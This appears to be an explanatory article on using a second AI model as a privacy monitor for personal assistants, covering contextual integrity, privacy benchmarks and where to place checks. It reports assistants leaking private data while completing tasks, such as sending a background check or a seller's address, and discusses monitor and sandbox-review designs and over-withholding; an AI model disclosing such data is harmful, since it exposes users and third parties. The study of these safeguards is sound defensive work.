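# Using a second AI model to check what a personal assistant discloses

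## What a privacy monitor is and what it has to judge

A privacy monitor is a second AI model that checks what a personal AI assistant is about to disclose or do. The assistant, called the primary model, talks to the user, reads the user's email, messages and accounts, and acts for the user, often by writing to other people. After the monitor's check, a program called a gate enforces the decision to allow the message or action, block it or ask the user. That decision can come from a model or from fixed rules.

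Muse, the assistant that Meta released in the United States in September 2026, works roughly this way. Muse can suggest an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

### What an assistant can reach, and where data can leave

A chatbot with no accounts attached has only what the user types into it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes something with a much longer reach. Muse works across the apps a person uses every day, opens a browser, fills in forms, sends email and negotiates on the person's behalf, and it carries on with long tasks after the person has closed the app. The technology news site SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among the things it needs to connect to. Muse also has a memory. In Meta's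 own example, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out invitations to a dinner party. (Those restrictions are personal data about the friends, who may never have dealt with Muse at all.)

Language models produce text, so an assistant acts through tool calls. A tool call is a request to act outside the conversation, such as sending an email or filling in a form. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs (for an email, the recipient, subject and body). The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text.

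Suppose a user asks an assistant to book an appointment with a new specialist. The assistant might call one tool to find free mornings in the calendar, another to search the mailbox for the referral letter, and another to submit the clinic's web form. The calendar and mailbox calls often return more personal data than the task needs. For example, the search for the referral letter may also return a message from a sibling about money. The model then fills in the form with all of this data in its context. Unless the developer has built in some separation, the model's choice of what to write is the only thing keeping the sibling's message out of the form.

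A personal assistant can disclose data in any tool call that reaches someone else. Emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, replies in a negotiation and search queries typed into a website can all carry data. Because the assistant has memory, a health detail from one week can turn up in a work email the next. The company that runs the assistant also receives data. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Muse keeps each user's data on a dedicated virtual computer and sends limited data out of it to run the model and collect telemetry.

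Account permissions only partly protect against leaks. Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. But an assistant needs both permissions to answer email, and with both it can leak what it reads.

### Leaks and over-withholding

A leak is a disclosure that violates the norms of the setting or the user's wishes. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests how well AI agents respect such norms, gives an example involving an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A human-resources employee asked the agent to send an update about a job candidate, using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent found the candidate's background-check record and sent it to the hiring manager, who did not need it.

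The update went out, so the agent succeeded by the usual measure. This seems typical. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks and found that most leaks came on steps where the agent completed its task but shared more than the recipients were authorised to know. Checking only whether the assistant did its job will therefore miss most leaks. The extra detail can be as ordinary as a home address. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse gave a seller's address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer.

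Over-withholding, the opposite mistake, is holding back information that the task needs and the norms allow. If the clinic asks why the patient needs a specialist and the assistant does not answer, the patient may not get the appointment. A monitor that blocked every message would prevent every leak, but users would turn it off.

Developers train assistants to be helpful, rewarding them for completing tasks and for giving answers that people rate as useful. This training gives a model practice in adding whatever makes an answer fuller, which can work against withholding information.

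Deliberate attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make the assistant hand over data, are a separate problem with its own defences.

### Contextual integrity

To call something a leak, a monitor needs a standard for which disclosures are acceptable. Most researchers who test assistants for leaks take theirs from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discusses surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards. Older theories had trouble explaining what was wrong with this surveillance, because the people being watched had kept nothing secret. Nissenbaum argued that information remains subject to the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that the theory has two types of norm.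 Norms of appropriateness determine what is fitting to reveal in a given setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Norms of distribution determine how information may pass from one party to another.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the later and fuller version. An information flow is one transfer of data, and it takes five parameters to describe it:

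- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Examples are consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement and a purchase. People act in roles, so the recipient is "a physician" or "an employer" and not just a name or an email address. Privacy is intact when the flow follows the legitimate norms of its context. Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified before anyone judges a flow, and cites large surveys in which people interpreted descriptions with a missing parameter in different ways.

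Nissenbaum's theory contains no presumption against sharing. Under the theory, an appropriate flow of information doesn't reduce privacy, so a monitor that blocks one protects nothing. This differs from the common idea of trading privacy for convenience, which assumes that every disclosure reduces privacy.

The other is that the theory depends on norms that people actually hold, which can be hard to identify. Nissenbaum allows that norms may be implicit, differ between cultures and change over time, and that they are much looser at a party than in a courtroom. She also concedes that critics may call it naive to presume in favour of settled norms, since powerful people may have settled them. She replies with a further test, which weighs a norm against the interests of those it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. That test is reasonable for a legislator,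 but a monitor with a second or two to clear an email will mostly have to use norms that somebody has already worked out. Where no norm is clear, it has to go by the user's own wishes.

### One medical history, two recipients

*CI-Bench* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a set of test cases from Google DeepMind, applies the five parameters to assistants. In its example, an assistant passes the user's medical history to the staff of a medical office in order to book an appointment. By default, physician-patient privilege covers this transfer. A contrasting case would be the same assistant including that history in a message to the user's employer to explain a morning's absence.

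| Parameter | Booking the appointment | Explaining the absence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | Clinic staff | Employer |
| Data subject | The user | The user |
| Information type | Medical history | Medical history |
| Transmission principle | In medical confidence | Ordinary work correspondence |
| Judgement | Appropriate | Leak |

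Both messages contain the same information about the same person. The second is a leak because of who receives it and on what terms. Nissenbaum's reasons for keeping patients' information from prospective employers also apply to current ones. One reason is that disclosure can harm the patient, for example through lost job opportunities. Another is that patients who fear their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own.

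Small changes can reverse the judgement. If the user wants adjusted hours because of an illness and tells the assistant to send the employer the relevant part of their medical history, the transmission principle is now the user's consent, and the message is fine. A clinic shouldn't automatically receive everything either. In a case study by Cheng and colleagues, an assistant is looking for an appointment at another office of the same doctor. It is appropriate to give the staff the user's location but not their birthday, though many other medical bookings would require it.

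Models can easily misidentify the recipient. When Cheng and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes of Gemini 1.0, an old Google model, the models were consistently worse at identifying the recipient than at identifying the type of information or what the user wanted. The researchers suggest that the models may not have been sensitive enough to a change of recipient, which is the difference between the clinic and the employer.

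### Why a filter for names and numbers fails

The simplest safeguard would be a filter that searches outgoing text for names, telephone numbers, addresses and similar details, and blocks whatever matches. Such filters are fast and predictable, but they get both messages in the medical example wrong.

The filter stops the clinic's form because it requires the patient's name, telephone number and insurance number. The message to the employer might say, "I start chemotherapy on Tuesday and will miss most mornings until March." The filter lets this through because it contains no name, number or address, even though the employer knows who it is about.

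A developer could add a list of medical words to the filter, which would then catch the message to the employer but also stop the referral letter to the clinic. A longer list would not help, because a filter that reads only the text must give the same verdict on the same text, whoever receives it. The same paragraph of medical history belongs in the letter to the clinic but not in the message to the employer, so either verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases. Nissenbaum makes the general point when she objects to accounts of privacy that depend on a single factor, such as whether the information is "sensitive".

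Giving the filter the recipient's address helps, but then it needs a rule that medical history may go to clinics and not to employers, which is already a contextual norm. The system also has to work out that an unfamiliar address belongs to a clinic, and that a remark about missing mornings is health information. Filters are still useful for data that hardly any message should contain, most clearly passwords. Meta goes further by storing passwords where Muse can use them without reading them. Most personal data is different because an assistant has to disclose it to somebody nearly every day.

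### What tests of models have found

If the judgement depends on context, a language model seems better suited to it than a word list, but in 2023 this was still an open question. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024) argued that stripping identifiers from data could not deal with the new risk, and introduced a benchmark called ConfAIde to test how well models handled it.

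ConfAIde has four tiers, each with more context than the last. In Tier 1, a model rates how sensitive people would consider ten types of information, such as a social security number. Tier 2 adds who collects the information and for what use, in 98 short descriptions. Tier 3 has 270 stories in which one person confides a secret to a second, who later has a reason to tell a third. The reason is often kind. For example, the third person may have the same rare disease as the first and be frightened. The model writes what the second person should say. Tier 4 is the closest to an assistant's work. The model receives the transcript of a meeting in which several people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party or a health problem, and a fact everyone needs, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins. The model has to write a summary for everyone who attended that includes the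 deadline but not the secret.

The models were the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, along with four others. These results are old and are little guide to the rates to expect from a model of late 2026.

| Measure | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3: revealed the secret at least once in ten runs | 22% | 93% |
| Tier 3: wrong answer when asked directly whether sharing was acceptable | 6% | 4% |
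| Tier 4 summary: revealed the secret, average over runs | 39% | 57% |
| Tier 4 summary: revealed the secret at least once in ten runs | 80% | 85% |
| Tier 4 summary: left out the fact everyone needed | 10% | 27% |

The 22% and 39% figures often appear side by side but measure different things. The 22% for Tier 3 is a worst case, in which a single slip in ten runs counts as a failure. The 39% for Tier 4 is an average, and its worst-case equivalent is 80%. The models made these mistakes even though the researchers had told them to respect privacy. Asking them to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4's average leakage in the summaries went from 39% to 40%.

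ChatGPT's Tier 3 results are the most suggestive for anyone building a monitor. It answered correctly 96% of the time when asked directly whether the second person might share the secret, but it gave the secret away in nearly every story when asked to write the reply. Mireshghallah and colleagues read the reasoning behind ChatGPT's failures and found that in about half of them, the model had acknowledged the importance of privacy and then revealed the secret. In another 38%, it had wrongly assumed that the listener already knew. They attributed some of GPT-4's leaks to its training to be helpful.

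A model can evidently judge a disclosure correctly when asked about it directly and still make that disclosure while working on a task. This is a decent argument for asking the question separately, but it is weaker than it looks because the correct answer to the direct question was "no" in every story, so a model that always refused would have had a perfect score. The test could not show whether any of these models would also have approved appropriate disclosures. The stories were also fairly clear-cut, with a majority of human raters favouring disclosure in only nine of the 270.

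Later benchmarks tested assistants with memory and tools. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, an August 2026 blog post by Schneier, describes one called CIMemories. Each of its invented users has more than 100 personal attributes, which are necessary to share for some tasks and inappropriate to share for others. Violations by OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks went from one to 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. A rate that looks negligible on a single task can add up for someone who uses an assistant all day. Telling the models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

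*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer's apps for the user, and twelve of them leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios were synthetic and deliberately hard, so the figures are better for ranking agents than for estimating how often leaks affect real users. Several of the agents that were best at their tasks were also among the leakiest.

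## Writing the rules for what may be shared

A monitor can judge disclosures by social norms, the law, the user's own choices or what the task needs, and these standards often conflict. For example, a clinic's online booking form may ask for an emergency contact. Most patients would expect the question, but no law requires them to answer it, and the clinic can book the appointment without one. A particular user may hate sharing a relative's number.

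### Four sources for a standard

Social norms are the obvious starting point, because contextual integrity defines privacy by them. A large language model learns many of these norms from its training text, so the monitor can use them before it has any information about the user. But the norms are vague, as Nissenbaum concedes, and what people generally expect may not be what a particular user wants.

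Law is the easiest source to turn into a rule because it is already written down. In the United States, someone who pays more than $10,000 in cash for a work of art has to supply a tax identification number, so an assistant that withholds the number is making a mistake, whatever the user prefers. But no statute covers most of what an assistant sends. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't stop a patient, or an assistant writing for a patient, from telling an employer about an illness.

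The user's wishes are the best basis for the rules when the data is about the user alone. Users can state their wishes in advance, or a monitor can infer them from past approvals and refusals. However, people find it hard to write their preferences as rules, new users have no past decisions to infer from, and past decisions can contradict one another.

The remaining standard is to share only what the task needs. *Protecting Users From Themselves*, by Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, applies it to what people tell chatbots: users should disclose only information that is both relevant and necessary to their goals. A monitor needs only the task and the message to apply this standard, and can use it to catch surplus detail in a message that had to be sent anyway. The standard is harsh for ordinary correspondence, though, because a thank-you note needs almost no personal information. The recipient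 also has a lot of control over what a task "needs". For example, an online shop can make date of birth necessary for placing an order by making it a compulsory field.

### The form-filling study

Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Google combined norms, law and task need in a working check. Their 2024 paper, *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, describes assistants they built to fill in web forms from a user's stored data. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025 as *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*. Forms suit this test because each field takes one item, which shows exactly what the assistant disclosed.

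The researchers wrote 14 scenarios, such as opening a US bank account, booking an annual check-up and subscribing to a burger restaurant's newsletter. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, turned each scenario into nine forms with seven fields each, making 126 in all. It also generated data for 18 fictional users from short descriptions such as "an average 65-year-old", and the researchers checked this data by hand. The data covers 51 items, from social security number to shoe size. All the fictional users live in the United States, which limits the range of norms that could apply.

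Eight human raters supplied the norms by scoring, from 1 to 5, how necessary and how relevant each item was in each scenario. An item is *necessary* if the form can't achieve its purpose without it, and *relevant* if at least some forms of that kind would ask for it, even as an optional extra. The raters estimated what US citizens in general would think. A 5 meant that almost all would agree, and a 3 meant that opinion was probably split and the assistant should ask the user.

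The raters still disagreed. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues counted an item as necessary if no rater scored it below 3, and as unnecessary if no rater scored it above 3. This gave 50 necessary items, 460 unnecessary ones and 232 marked "unsure". (The counts add up to 742, although 51 items and 14 scenarios make only 714 pairs.) The researchers then overrode the raters wherever they found a statute that applied, which changed the totals to 87 necessary, 470 unnecessary and 185 unsure. This settled only about a fifth of the unsure cases, mostly in favour of disclosure.

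### Filling in an information flow card

An information flow card is a short list of facts about one disclosure, which a model writes out before judging it. The study prompts the model to identify the sender, the receiver, the type of information, the person it is about and the context. The first four are parameters of contextual integrity, and context replaces the fifth, the transmission principle. The model then judges whether the form's goal requires the item, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure".

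A card for the emergency-contact field on a check-up form might look like this:

| Line of the card | Entry | Where the model finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the patient | The user's request |
| Receiver | The clinic's booking staff | The form's heading and description |
| Information type | A name and telephone number | The label of the field |
| Information subject | A relative or friend of the patient | The label of the field |
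| Context | Healthcare, booking a routine appointment | The form's heading and description |

The study's prompt used necessity as the standard, so the model now has to decide whether the form needs the item to do its job. A clinic can reserve a slot without an emergency contact, so the answer is "no" and the gate leaves the field blank. If the standard were relevance, the answer would be "yes", since plenty of clinics ask for one. The facts on the card are the same under either standard, so the developer still has to choose between them.

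### How the designs compared

In the simplest design, called self-censoring, one model fills in the form and leaves out whatever it judges unnecessary. The other designs split the work between a monitor (the paper's word is "supervisor"), which rules on each field, and a separate model, which fills in only the approved fields. One version of the monitor gives only a verdict, another gives its reasons first, and a third writes a card first.

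The assistant should have left some fields empty. Leakage in the table below is the share of those fields in which it wrote anything. Usefulness is the share of needed fields that it filled in correctly.

| Design (leakage / usefulness) | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Pro | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censoring | 21% / 79% | 46% / 71% | 77% / 72% |
| Monitor, bare verdict | 3% / 82% | 1% / 66% | 38% / 84% |
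| Monitor, reasons first | 2% / 79% | 0% / 56% | 27% / 79% |
| Monitor, card first | 1% / 86% | 4% / 72% | 6% / 81% |

With the two Gemini models, nearly all the fall in leakage came from separating the monitor from the filler. The card mainly made the assistant more useful, because the monitor blocked fewer fields that the form needed. With Mistral Small, a weaker model, the card also cut leakage substantially. The monitors in these runs were given the form but not the user's data. When the researchers also gave the bare-verdict monitor the data on Gemini Pro, leakage rose from 1% to 17%.

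The averages don't show how badly the card-based design handled some types of information. It leaked no health information, but it filled in only 25% of the health fields that the forms needed, a gap that a patient booking an appointment would notice. For contact details, it filled in 96% of the needed fields but leaked information in 52% of those that should have stayed empty.

These models are old, and the forms are much tidier than email, where a monitor must first find the personal details in free text. The comparison between designs is probably more useful than the figures.

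### Using the user's past choices

One of the eight raters marked far fewer items as necessary than the others did. For example, this rater thought a US credit card application didn't need a social security number, which is technically right because non-citizens can use other identification. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tried to fit the card-based monitor to this person by adding to its prompt that the user lives abroad and prefers to share much less than needed. By the rater's own labels, average leakage fell from 17% to 1%, but usefulness fell from 83% to 51%. The description made the monitor withhold more in general, without specifying which items this person minded sharing.

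A person's past decisions about sharing data carry more detail than a description of their preferences. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using such decisions. They used two existing surveys in which people had judged long lists of data-sharing requests, one about smart-home voice assistants and the other about student records. They gave a model 60 of each person's judgements and asked it to predict 10 others.

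The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5, calculated separately for approvals and refusals. The F1 score for approvals is high only if most of the approvals the model predicted were right and it found most of the real ones.

| What the model worked from | Smart home: approvals / refusals | Decided, of 5,000 | Student records: approvals / refusals | Decided, of 3,020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
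| Its own knowledge of norms | 27.1 / 78.3 | All | 62.9 / 55.6 | All |
| A written list of norms | 58.4 / 71.1 | All | 51.2 / 69.2 | All |
| The user's past choices | 79.0 / 90.6 | All | 74.0 / 82.9 | All |
| Past choices, may answer "undetermined" | 80.0 / 91.1 | 4,921 | 74.4 / 83.2 | 2,961 |
| Logical entailment | 87.4 / 94.2 | 3,810 | 84.8 / 89.2 | 1,603 |

General norms did badly. They scored 78.3 on smart-home refusals, slightly below the 78.6 that a monitor would have scored by refusing everything, since people had refused 65% of those requests. The written norms came from the surveys' own results but still missed a lot, because a list of what most people think doesn't account for those who disagree.

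Showing the model past choices helped far more, but its reasoning was unreliable. Flemings and colleagues read 20 of the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when it was required to explain its answers. In 14 of them, the model had treated two different things as equivalent. For example, one user had let close friends and parents see their contacts, and the model treated housemates as similar enough. In five others of the 20, the model found no close precedent and refused, when the correct answer was that it couldn't tell.

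Their own method, ARIEL, takes the final inference away from the model. One decision entails another if the second has to follow from the first. Suppose a user once let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, and the bank now wants part of the number for the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so the approval carries over. ARIEL reaches such conclusions in five steps:

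1. A language model sorts the possible values of each parameter into levels. Types of data run from least to most sensitive, for example, and recipients from most to least trusted. The model uses the person's past decisions, and falls back on general norms where those give no guidance.
2. When a new request arrives, a program picks out the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
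3. The model assigns the two differing values to their levels.
4. Fixed rules compare the levels. An approval carries over to a new request at the same level or a lower one, and a refusal carries over to one at the same level or a higher one. In any other case, nothing follows.
5. The program counts the approvals and refusals that carried over, and the majority wins. If there is a tie, or if nothing carried over, the user decides.

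In the fourth step, R′ is the old request, R is the new one, and R′ ≤ R means that R′ is no higher than R on the relevant levels. If R′ was refused, R is refused too when R′ ≤ R. If R′ was approved, R is approved too when R ≤ R′. Approving the partial number therefore does not determine whether the full one may be shared, and that request would go to the user.

Flemings and colleagues report that entailment cut the error on approvals by up to 40.6%. The largest cut was for GPT-5 on student records, where the score rose from 74.4 to 84.8. But ARIEL decided only 53% of those requests and left the rest to the user. On the requests ARIEL decided, the plain prompt with past choices already scored 82.0. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying which requests to hand over, as the researchers also conclude. This is still valuable, because GPT-5 handed over only 59 of the 3,020 requests when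 given the option.

The method also needs less history. When the history was cut from 60 past choices to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for smart-home approvals fell by 3.4 points under ARIEL and by 8.8 points under the plain prompt, although ARIEL then left more decisions to the user. The method is weakest at its first step, ordering the levels. Of 20 errors examined, ten came from badly ordered levels, often because a recipient such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the history. Five more arose because people had contradicted themselves. An advantage of the method is that a user can trace any verdict to the earlier decision behind it, but the levels that connect the two are partly a model's guess.

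### Does a monitor built on average norms protect anybody?

These results suggest an objection to general norms, which is that a monitor built on the average person protects nobody in particular. Good evidence that people disagree comes from *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which showed 169 people in the US scenarios that other researchers had already classed as violating a privacy norm. For each scenario, participants judged nine versions of the message, which varied in how detailed they were and how much they revealed about the identity of the person concerned. In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions and rejected others, whereas they would have rejected nearly all of them if the norm had settled the matter. On average, two people judging the same scenario from the same position agreed on 59% of the versions, when tossing coins would have given 50%.

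Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people to rate how private various texts were. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many of the 13 language models given the same texts closely matched the average human rating, but they matched individuals only about as well as individuals matched each other. The models also tended to rate texts as more private than people did, which in a monitor would mean more false alarms. The texts didn't specify a recipient, so some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different readers. But people also disagree when the recipient is clear. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 203 people set permissions for an imagined future assistant. Few items got the same verdict from everyone, and the same person might share their location with one app but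 not another.

The objection holds for contested cases like these, but not for a large class of easy ones. In the form-filling study, no rater took the opposite side on about 69% of item-scenario pairs. Hardly anyone would say that a burger restaurant's newsletter needs a passport number, and a monitor that blocks that disclosure protects every user. Studies of disagreement also tend to pick difficult scenarios, as Guo and colleagues did on purpose, so people probably disagree less about an assistant's everyday messages.

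Averaging is also a poor way to use norms. If half of users would share an item and half would not, an average score reflects neither group's preference. Under the form-filling study's rule, a single dissenting rater can make an item "unsure", so the same split gives the assistant a reason to ask the user.

These studies suggest an order of precedence. Law comes first where it applies, followed by the user's express instructions about their own data. Norms that nearly everyone holds can settle the easy cases that remain, and past choices can settle the contested ones. The monitor should ask the user about anything left over, and the answer might become a standing permission that covers all later actions of the same kind. Considering what the task needs is most useful for trimming detail from a message that is otherwise fine. This is a reasonable design, but none of the studies tested it as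 a whole.

### Other people's data

An inbox contains a lot of information about people other than its owner, and the owner's preferences can't settle what should happen to that information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but ended up involving others. Such an assistant typically has one owner for its memory and permissions, and one set of preferences. A friend's email about a divorce therefore becomes part of the user's data, with no record of what the friend would allow.

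The information flow card has a related gap, because it has only one line for the person the information is about. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) add "secondary subjects", meaning anyone else whom the same data exposes, such as the other people in a group photo. They tested eight open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Six recognised that data belonged to several people more than 90% of the time, but seven scored below 74% at naming the secondary subjects. The second result matters more, because the right answer to whether data belonged to several people was always "yes", and because a monitor can't apply a rule about someone it hasn't identified.

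Guo and colleagues argue that users should not be the sole authority over other people's information. Their own data complicates the argument a little, because participants who imagined sending someone else's information were about as wary of identifying details as participants who imagined being that person. Users may not be careless with other people's privacy on average, at least in a survey, but a user who is careless could still expose a friend's information.

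The same data supports leaving out people's identities by default. When a message concerned someone other than the sender, participants accepted roughly 72% of the versions that didn't identify the person and only 15% to 25% of those that fully did, depending on how much they valued privacy. They were also less tolerant of identifying details when an AI assistant sent the message, so norms taken from human correspondence may be too lax for assistants. This default offers less protection in personal email, where the recipient can often work out who is meant, such as which friend is getting divorced.

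The wording of the privacy rule makes a large difference to what an agent discloses. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports a test of an agent with access to several people's profiles. With no privacy rule, when the agent was asked about facts that a person had never mentioned aloud, it disclosed them 47.5% of the time. A rule to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%. The agent also answered fewer questions about facts that were already public, 61.5% instead of 75.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. A stricter rule made each profile confidential to its owner and told the agent to say that it didn't know. This cut disclosures to 8.8%, but the agent then answered only 20.5% of the questions about public facts.

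The milder rule depends on where the information has already been, which is close to Nissenbaum's idea that information keeps the norms of the setting it came from. For email, the rule might let the assistant mention a third person's affairs only to people who already know about them, or whom that person would expect the user to tell. A friend who mentions a nut allergy before a dinner party expects the host to tell the caterer. The friend who wrote about a divorce probably expects the user to tell nobody, so the assistant should at least ask the user before mentioning it.

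## Choosing where the monitor sits and what it sees

A developer can run the privacy check before the assistant reads the user's data, after it drafts a message, or when it makes the tool call that sends the message. In the earlier example of booking a specialist, the search for a referral letter also returned a sibling's message about money. An early check could keep the assistant from seeing the sibling's message, so that a later check wouldn't have to spot its contents in what the assistant wrote.

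### Before the assistant reads the data

An assistant can't leak what it never received. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, turned this idea into a design with two language models. The models they used are long out of date, but the design is still a clear example of checking early. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant.
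2. One model, the data minimiser, receives the task and all of the user's data. It judges, item by item, whether revealing the item would be appropriate for this task, and copies out the items that pass.
3. The assistant, which is the other model, receives only those items and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for something the assistant doesn't have, the request can go to the user, who may release that one item.

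U is the user's data, t is the task and d is a short privacy instruction, for example to share what the goal requires. The minimiser M reduces U to a smaller set, U_min = M_d(t, U). When the restaurant asks a question q, the assistant A answers with A_d(q, t, U_min). The minimiser never receives q, so nothing the restaurant writes can change what the minimiser releases. Bagdasarian and colleagues separated the two models mainly to stop outsiders from persuading an assistant to overshare, and their design resisted such attacks far better than an assistant that held all the data.

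The tests also included ordinary questions with no trick in them, such as a restaurant asking for the user's relationship status. These are a better guide to everyday mistakes. The table compares an assistant that held all the data with one that received only the minimised set. The results are for 20 fictional users on the easier part of the test, where it was fairly clear what each task needed.

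| Model | Needed items shared: all data / minimised | Private items withheld: all data / minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% / 88.7% | 94.4% / 97.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% / 65.5% | 95.7% / 97.6% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% / 78.9% | 93.8% / 97.0% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% / 83.2% | 88.9% / 95.7% |

With Gemini Ultra, minimising halved the leaks, from 5.6% to 2.8%, but the share of needed items that the assistant failed to provide rose from 1.1% to 11.3%. Many users would consider that a bad trade. It was a much better one on the harder part of the test, which added data and tasks where the right answer was less obvious. There, Gemini Ultra's leaks fell from 21.5% to 7.2%, and the share of needed items it provided fell from 83.5% to 77.2%. Minimising seems to be most useful where the assistant's own judgement is poor. (Gemini Ultra also wrote the labels for what was appropriate, which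 probably flatters its scores.)

The minimiser depends heavily on a clear task description. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced each description with only the task's general area, such as "healthcare", the share of private items withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% on average. For movie recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50%, but for a doctor's appointment it stayed at 100%.

This is a problem for assistants that work without specific instructions, such as OpenAI's always-on dots, which look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill. Nobody had set a task that mentioned the bill, so a minimiser would have had little basis for deciding whether the dot should read it.

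Real data is also messier than the test data, which had 26 labelled items per person, such as a phone number or a list of allergies. A referral letter might contain both the diagnosis the clinic needs and an unrelated one from years ago. The minimiser would have to extract the relevant part or release the whole letter. Even tidy items can reveal more than intended. The researchers point out that an email address made of a first and last name reveals the person's name and allows a fair guess at their gender and ethnicity.

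Minimising doesn't control where data goes once the assistant has it. Suppose the user writes, "Book the specialist and tell my manager I'll be out that morning." The referral letter passes the minimiser because the clinic needs it. The assistant then has the letter in its context while it writes to the manager. A developer could split the request into two tasks with separate data, but something would have to recognise that the request needed splitting.

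Other products restrict reading in cruder ways. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gate that selects which websites are relevant to a task. The full design has one list of sites that the assistant may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser withholds everything else, including adverts embedded in a permitted page. Google's initial version tracked only the second list.

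ChatGPT has a much blunter setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, it turns off live access to connected accounts and any actions that would change something in them. It also disables the Finances tool and shopping agents, a big loss for someone who wanted a personal assistant.

Minimising adds only a modest delay because the minimiser can run once, at the start of a task. Longer delays come when it has withheld too much. If a doctor's office asks about exercise habits that the user didn't mention in the request, the assistant has to stop until the user replies.

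### On the drafted reply

A monitor can instead check the assistant's exact words after they are written, which is useful because many leaks depend on how much detail the assistant includes. "I have a medical appointment on Thursday" is a normal thing to tell a manager, but "I'm seeing an oncologist on Thursday" may not be. Both sentences draw on the same calendar entry, so a minimiser that released the entry would have allowed either.

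Mistakes are also easy to fix at this stage. The monitor can ask the assistant to remove one phrase from the draft, and the manager still gets the message. Withholding the calendar entry at the start might have left the assistant unable to say which morning the user would be away.

However, the assistant has already read the data, so the monitor has to catch every unsuitable detail that made it into the text. The monitor also can't prevent disclosures the assistant made while preparing the draft. If the assistant typed the user's symptoms into a clinic's website to find the right department, the clinic has them even if the email is never sent.

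The draft may not be the whole message, either. The body of an email doesn't show who is copied, what an attachment contains, or whether the sibling's message is in the quoted thread underneath. Some disclosures involve no draft. For example, when an assistant shares a folder, it discloses every file inside.

Checking drafts adds at least one model call per message, and the monitor can't make a final decision until the draft is complete. A few seconds' delay hardly matters for email, but it matters more in a live negotiation or in a chat where the other person expects the text to appear as the assistant writes it. The form-filling monitor built by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues didn't need to wait for a draft because it checked each field before another model filled anything in. This works because a form lists its fields in advance, whereas an email could disclose almost anything.

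### At the tool call

One gate at the tool call can cover emails, forms, calendar invitations and shared folders. It can also check the final version of an action, including the actual recipients and attachments. Even a request to open a web page can disclose personal data, because a model can write it into the address. Parker describes a fixed check in Chrome that limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

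A check at this point can't undo earlier calls. An assistant could give a buyer the user's street in one message and the house number in another, and a monitor that judged each message separately might accept both. The gate also can't control the data that the assistant's developer receives to run the model, because sending that data isn't a tool call.

Checking every call would slow an assistant down, since a single task may involve dozens. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows one way to reduce the number of checks. It normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit some of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that reviews only the actions that would reach outside the sandbox. In their illustration from internal use, 10,000 actions broke down like this:

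| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
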